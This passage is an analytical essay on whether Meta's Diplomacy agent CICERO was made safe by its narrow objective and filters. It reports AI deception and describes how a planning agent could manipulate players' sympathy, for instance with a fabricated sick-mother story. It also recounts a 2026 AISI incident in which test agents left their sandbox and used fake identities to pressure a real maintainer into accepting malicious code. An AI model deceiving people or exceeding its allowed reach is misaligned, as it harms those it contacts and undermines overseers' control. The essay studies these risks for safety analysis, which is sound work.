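The reply does address one concern. Live Science's *'Master of deception'* reports scientists' warning that the skills AI systems use to deceive people in games could spill over into other areas. Peter Park, who led the survey that accused CICERO of premeditated deception, named fraud and election interference among the dangers. He told Aron, in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?*, that AI systems generally deceive because deception was the best way to do well at their training task.

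That explanation doesn't fit CICERO's dialogue model well, because the model never learned from its scores which lies work. It may have learned some effective lies from the people it imitated, but probably no more than anyone could learn from reading old games. Meta also published CICERO's code, so others could develop it further even though Meta has no plans to. Still, the risk that someone will reuse it for fraud seems small, particularly now that much stronger language models are easy to get.

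Training a program solely for Diplomacy limits what it tries to achieve, but its effects can still extend beyond the game. CICERO sends messages to human players, and those messages can affect their lives even if its skills don't transfer to other settings.

Some of those results would be accidents, such as a remark that hurts someone. CICERO learned to write from webDiplomacy's players, so each of its messages should be about as likely to cause an accident as one of theirs, or somewhat less likely after filtering. But it could play far more games than any of them, and so could cause more accidents in total.

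Other effects outside the game could help CICERO win. Suppose it is playing Austria and has eight drafts of a message to Italy, one of which says that Austria's player has a sick mother. If people in the training games went easy on players who wrote such things, CICERO would predict gentler orders from Italy, and the value filter would rate this draft highly. CICERO would then be using a real person's sympathy to reach a goal that is still on the board.

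In practice, the filter was too weak to exploit this much. If CICERO picked among the eight drafts at random, it would send the one about the sick mother 12.5% of the time. When the filter acts, about 15% of the time, it leaves five drafts to choose from, so the overall chance is

$$0.85 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 0.15 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 13.6\%$$

A filter that always chose the highest-rated draft would send a message that plays on people's feelings whenever that message was rated highest. The team rejected this rule because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. They don't mention manipulation as a reason, but the gentler rule they used also left CICERO with little ability to select such messages.

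### Blocking links, addresses and personal talk

Some of CICERO's other filters limited what it could talk about and where it could send people. They blocked links, email addresses, common names and about 100 words and phrases to do with life outside the game. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often these and other simple filters acted on 1,330 raw drafts from CICERO's first 15 official games:

| Reason for blocking | Drafts blocked |
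|---|---|
| Too short | 133 (10.0%) |
| Exact repeat of an earlier message | 51 (3.8%) |
| Links, addresses, names, imitations of the site's automatic notices and other formatting problems | 14 (1.1%) |
| Listed words and phrases about life outside the game | 10 (0.8%) |
| Offensive or rude language | 4 (0.3%) |

The last three rows make up about 2% of the drafts. CICERO may simply have stuck to the game most of the time, as players with five minutes per turn tend to do. But the table includes only drafts the filters caught, and the team didn't report how many off-topic drafts got through.

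The filters' stated purposes were more modest than closing the channel. The team blocked links, addresses and names to further protect the people whose messages were in the training data, because language models sometimes repeat what they have learned. They drew up the list of phrases to stop CICERO making things up. During the games, CICERO also accessed webDiplomacy through a connection that removed personal details, so it would probably never have received a phone number typed by Italy's player.

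Together these measures made it hard for CICERO to send a player to another website or move the conversation to email. But the list blocked particular words rather than subjects, which is how the story about the girlfriend got through. The measures could also miss a plea to stay up for one more game, or a false claim that Russia's player cheats, because either can be written without links or unusual words.

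The filter for offensive language shows how hard it is to do better. Ordinary classifiers for abusive text were no use because messages like "Let's attack France" are polite in Diplomacy. The team began with a public list of offensive words, then added hostile phrases from old games and insults the dialogue model produced when given openings like "He's such a...". The team reported that this prevented most but not all bad behaviour.

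The designers could instead have blocked everything except messages about game actions. When Wongkamjan and colleagues did roughly this to copies of CICERO, the copies' results didn't seem to suffer, although people may be less willing to ally with a player who never greets them. Such a filter would have stopped the girlfriend story and probably most remarks that could hurt someone, but not a false promise of support in Bulgaria.

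### Five programs with the same objective

CICERO is only one of many programs that could pursue a Diplomacy score. Suppose that Austria's objective never changes, and that its designers change only what it can output and how far ahead it plans:

| Version of the program | What it can newly do to people | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Orders only | Surprise or annoy them with its moves | Skill at the game |
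| Fixed proposals | Get them to rely on an agreement | Predictions of how people respond to each proposal |
| Free English, planning one turn ahead | Tell them anything, on any subject | A language model that imitates people |
| Free English, modelling each person over time | Build up trust, guilt or dependence for later use | A model of how people change over a long conversation |
| The same, with links or payments | Involve websites, money and people outside the game | Knowledge of how those work, and plans that use them |

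Suppose a program plays Austria. If it can only submit orders, it is like Diplodocus: Italy's player may read something into its moves, but it can't ask them for anything. With a menu of proposals, it can also say yes to Italy's request for support and then attack Greece instead. The lie may spoil the player's evening or even a friendship, but the program still can't discuss anything that isn't on the map.

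Free English removes that limit, even for a program with little skill. The program can affect people outside the game just by writing what people write, including messages about their jobs, their families and each other. It doesn't have to understand people or plan anything outside the game. At this stage, roughly where CICERO was, most effects outside the game would be accidental.

Giving the program a longer-term model of the person doesn't add a single new output, but it makes a large difference. Suppose that Italy has a 90% chance each turn of leaving Austria alone, and that the story about the sick mother would raise this to 95% from the next turn onwards. The story changes nothing on the current turn, so a planner that looks no further gives it no value. A planner that looks at the following six turns would compare the chances that the peace lasts throughout:

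$$0.95^6 - 0.90^6 \approx 0.735 - 0.531 = 0.204$$

If an Italian attack would lower Austria's score by 7 points, the story is now worth about 1.4 points. CICERO's value filter would start to act when drafts differ by half that much. Italy's feelings have become useful for winning the game, even though nobody told the program to consider them.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggested this change, writing that considering the long-term effect of dialogue on relationships might let CICERO "deploy dialogue more strategically". Some agents built on general language models already have part of what this would require, a diary they can reread on later turns.

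If an agent playing Austria could send links or payments, it could offer Italy's player £20 to leave Greece, or pay a stranger to join the league and support Austria. This would break webDiplomacy's rules, but it wouldn't lower Austria's score. A narrow domain would still offer some protection, because a planner that knows only about orders could not work out how to use a payment button. A language model that imitates people might press it by accident, though.

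These cases show what could happen but not how often. The most effective way to influence someone's orders is usually to talk about orders. In the human games that Li and colleagues studied, discussing moves was more closely linked to success than sharing personal thoughts was. A program trained to win would therefore probably talk mostly about moves too. But a program that plans well would also look for exceptions, such as a lonely or trusting opponent who may be easier to influence through personal conversation.

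CICERO was harmless in large part because its capability was low. Jonathan May, whose group ran the later games with people, told USC Viterbi that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and doesn't react much to what other players say. The second remark is an exaggeration, since CICERO's plans did change with its conversations, but its modest record of changing people's orders supports the first.

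Low capability is also easy to lose. Someone could replace CICERO's small language model with a current one, of the kind that has out-persuaded trained debaters, without changing the agent's objective, its list of blocked phrases or anything else people usually mean by calling it narrow.

### When text is the only output

Ten years before CICERO, writers on much more powerful AI were asking whether a system that could only produce text would be safe. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

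Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike that route can choose another, and the software has no reason to trick them into accepting the first. He thought that even a very intelligent AI would be far safer if it worked like this.

CICERO was close to being a tool when it advised players in the study by Gu and colleagues. In the league, it sent the same kind of text directly to other players. Writing "Sure thing!" to Italy was itself an action, chosen partly for the orders Italy would give in response.

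A program that negotiates is an agent rather than a tool if it selects its words for their effect on the reader. The fact that its output is text doesn't settle the question. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, doesn't test several descriptions of a route to see which will make the driver take it. CICERO's value filter ran a weak version of this test on Italy.

Karnofsky also expected a tool to treat its data as fixed, or to collect more only through simple steps that people had judged safe in advance. A negotiator can't easily work that way, because it finds out what Italy is planning by asking, and the question may change the plan.

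A plain display helps because it lets a person reject a bad idea. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes an AI that has to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. The user's choice looks easy in this example, but it would be harder if the AI had worded its summaries to get one of the plans accepted.

Tool mode also protects only the user. If a player sends Russia a false promise that CICERO suggested, the player knows where it came from but Russia doesn't. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the same debate, points out that people can misuse even a tool that is safe in itself.

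In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a related proposal, Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, they considered physical isolation, which questions are safe to ask, and whether the oracle could manipulate the people around it (social engineering).

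An oracle might influence its users even if its only goal were to answer correctly. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that its responses could steer users towards easy questions, since it would then get more of them right. The long-term planner in the Diplomacy example has the same kind of incentive. Both programs have a narrow objective and can do better at it by changing the person they interact with.

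Karnofsky objected that people who discussed oracles usually imagined an agent trapped in a box with a goal of its own, whereas his tool would have no goal. By that standard CICERO was an agent, though much less capable than the superintelligent oracles that worried Armstrong and colleagues. It was still less confined in one respect than an oracle needs to be. An oracle's owners can decide who reads its answers and train those people to be suspicious, but CICERO wrote to 82 people who didn't know a machine was writing to them.

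### Test agents on the open internet

A 2026 incident involved agents with a limited task and very few limits on their outputs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given them a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, some of the agents went beyond the simulation and took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

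In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, a real person, to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the agent's attempts to complete the task.

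This happened under unusual conditions, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had also set up some of the prompts wrongly, so that the challenge appeared to have no legitimate solution, though some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions in only 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The investigators don't yet know how far the agents understood that the people were real.

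The agents also differed from CICERO in nearly every way that matters for the argument from narrowness. They ran on general models with broad knowledge, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes such agents as connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on their own. They could open accounts and find new people to contact, while CICERO could write only to the other six players in its game and its planner handled only orders. The incident therefore isn't evidence that CICERO would have harassed anyone. But it is a reason not to rely on the first premise alone, because the agents' actions reached a stranger even though their task concerned only a simulated network.

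Human caution stopped the malicious code, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. Most of its changes concern what agents can reach and how quickly staff can step in. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and finer controls on internet access. AISI also says good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.
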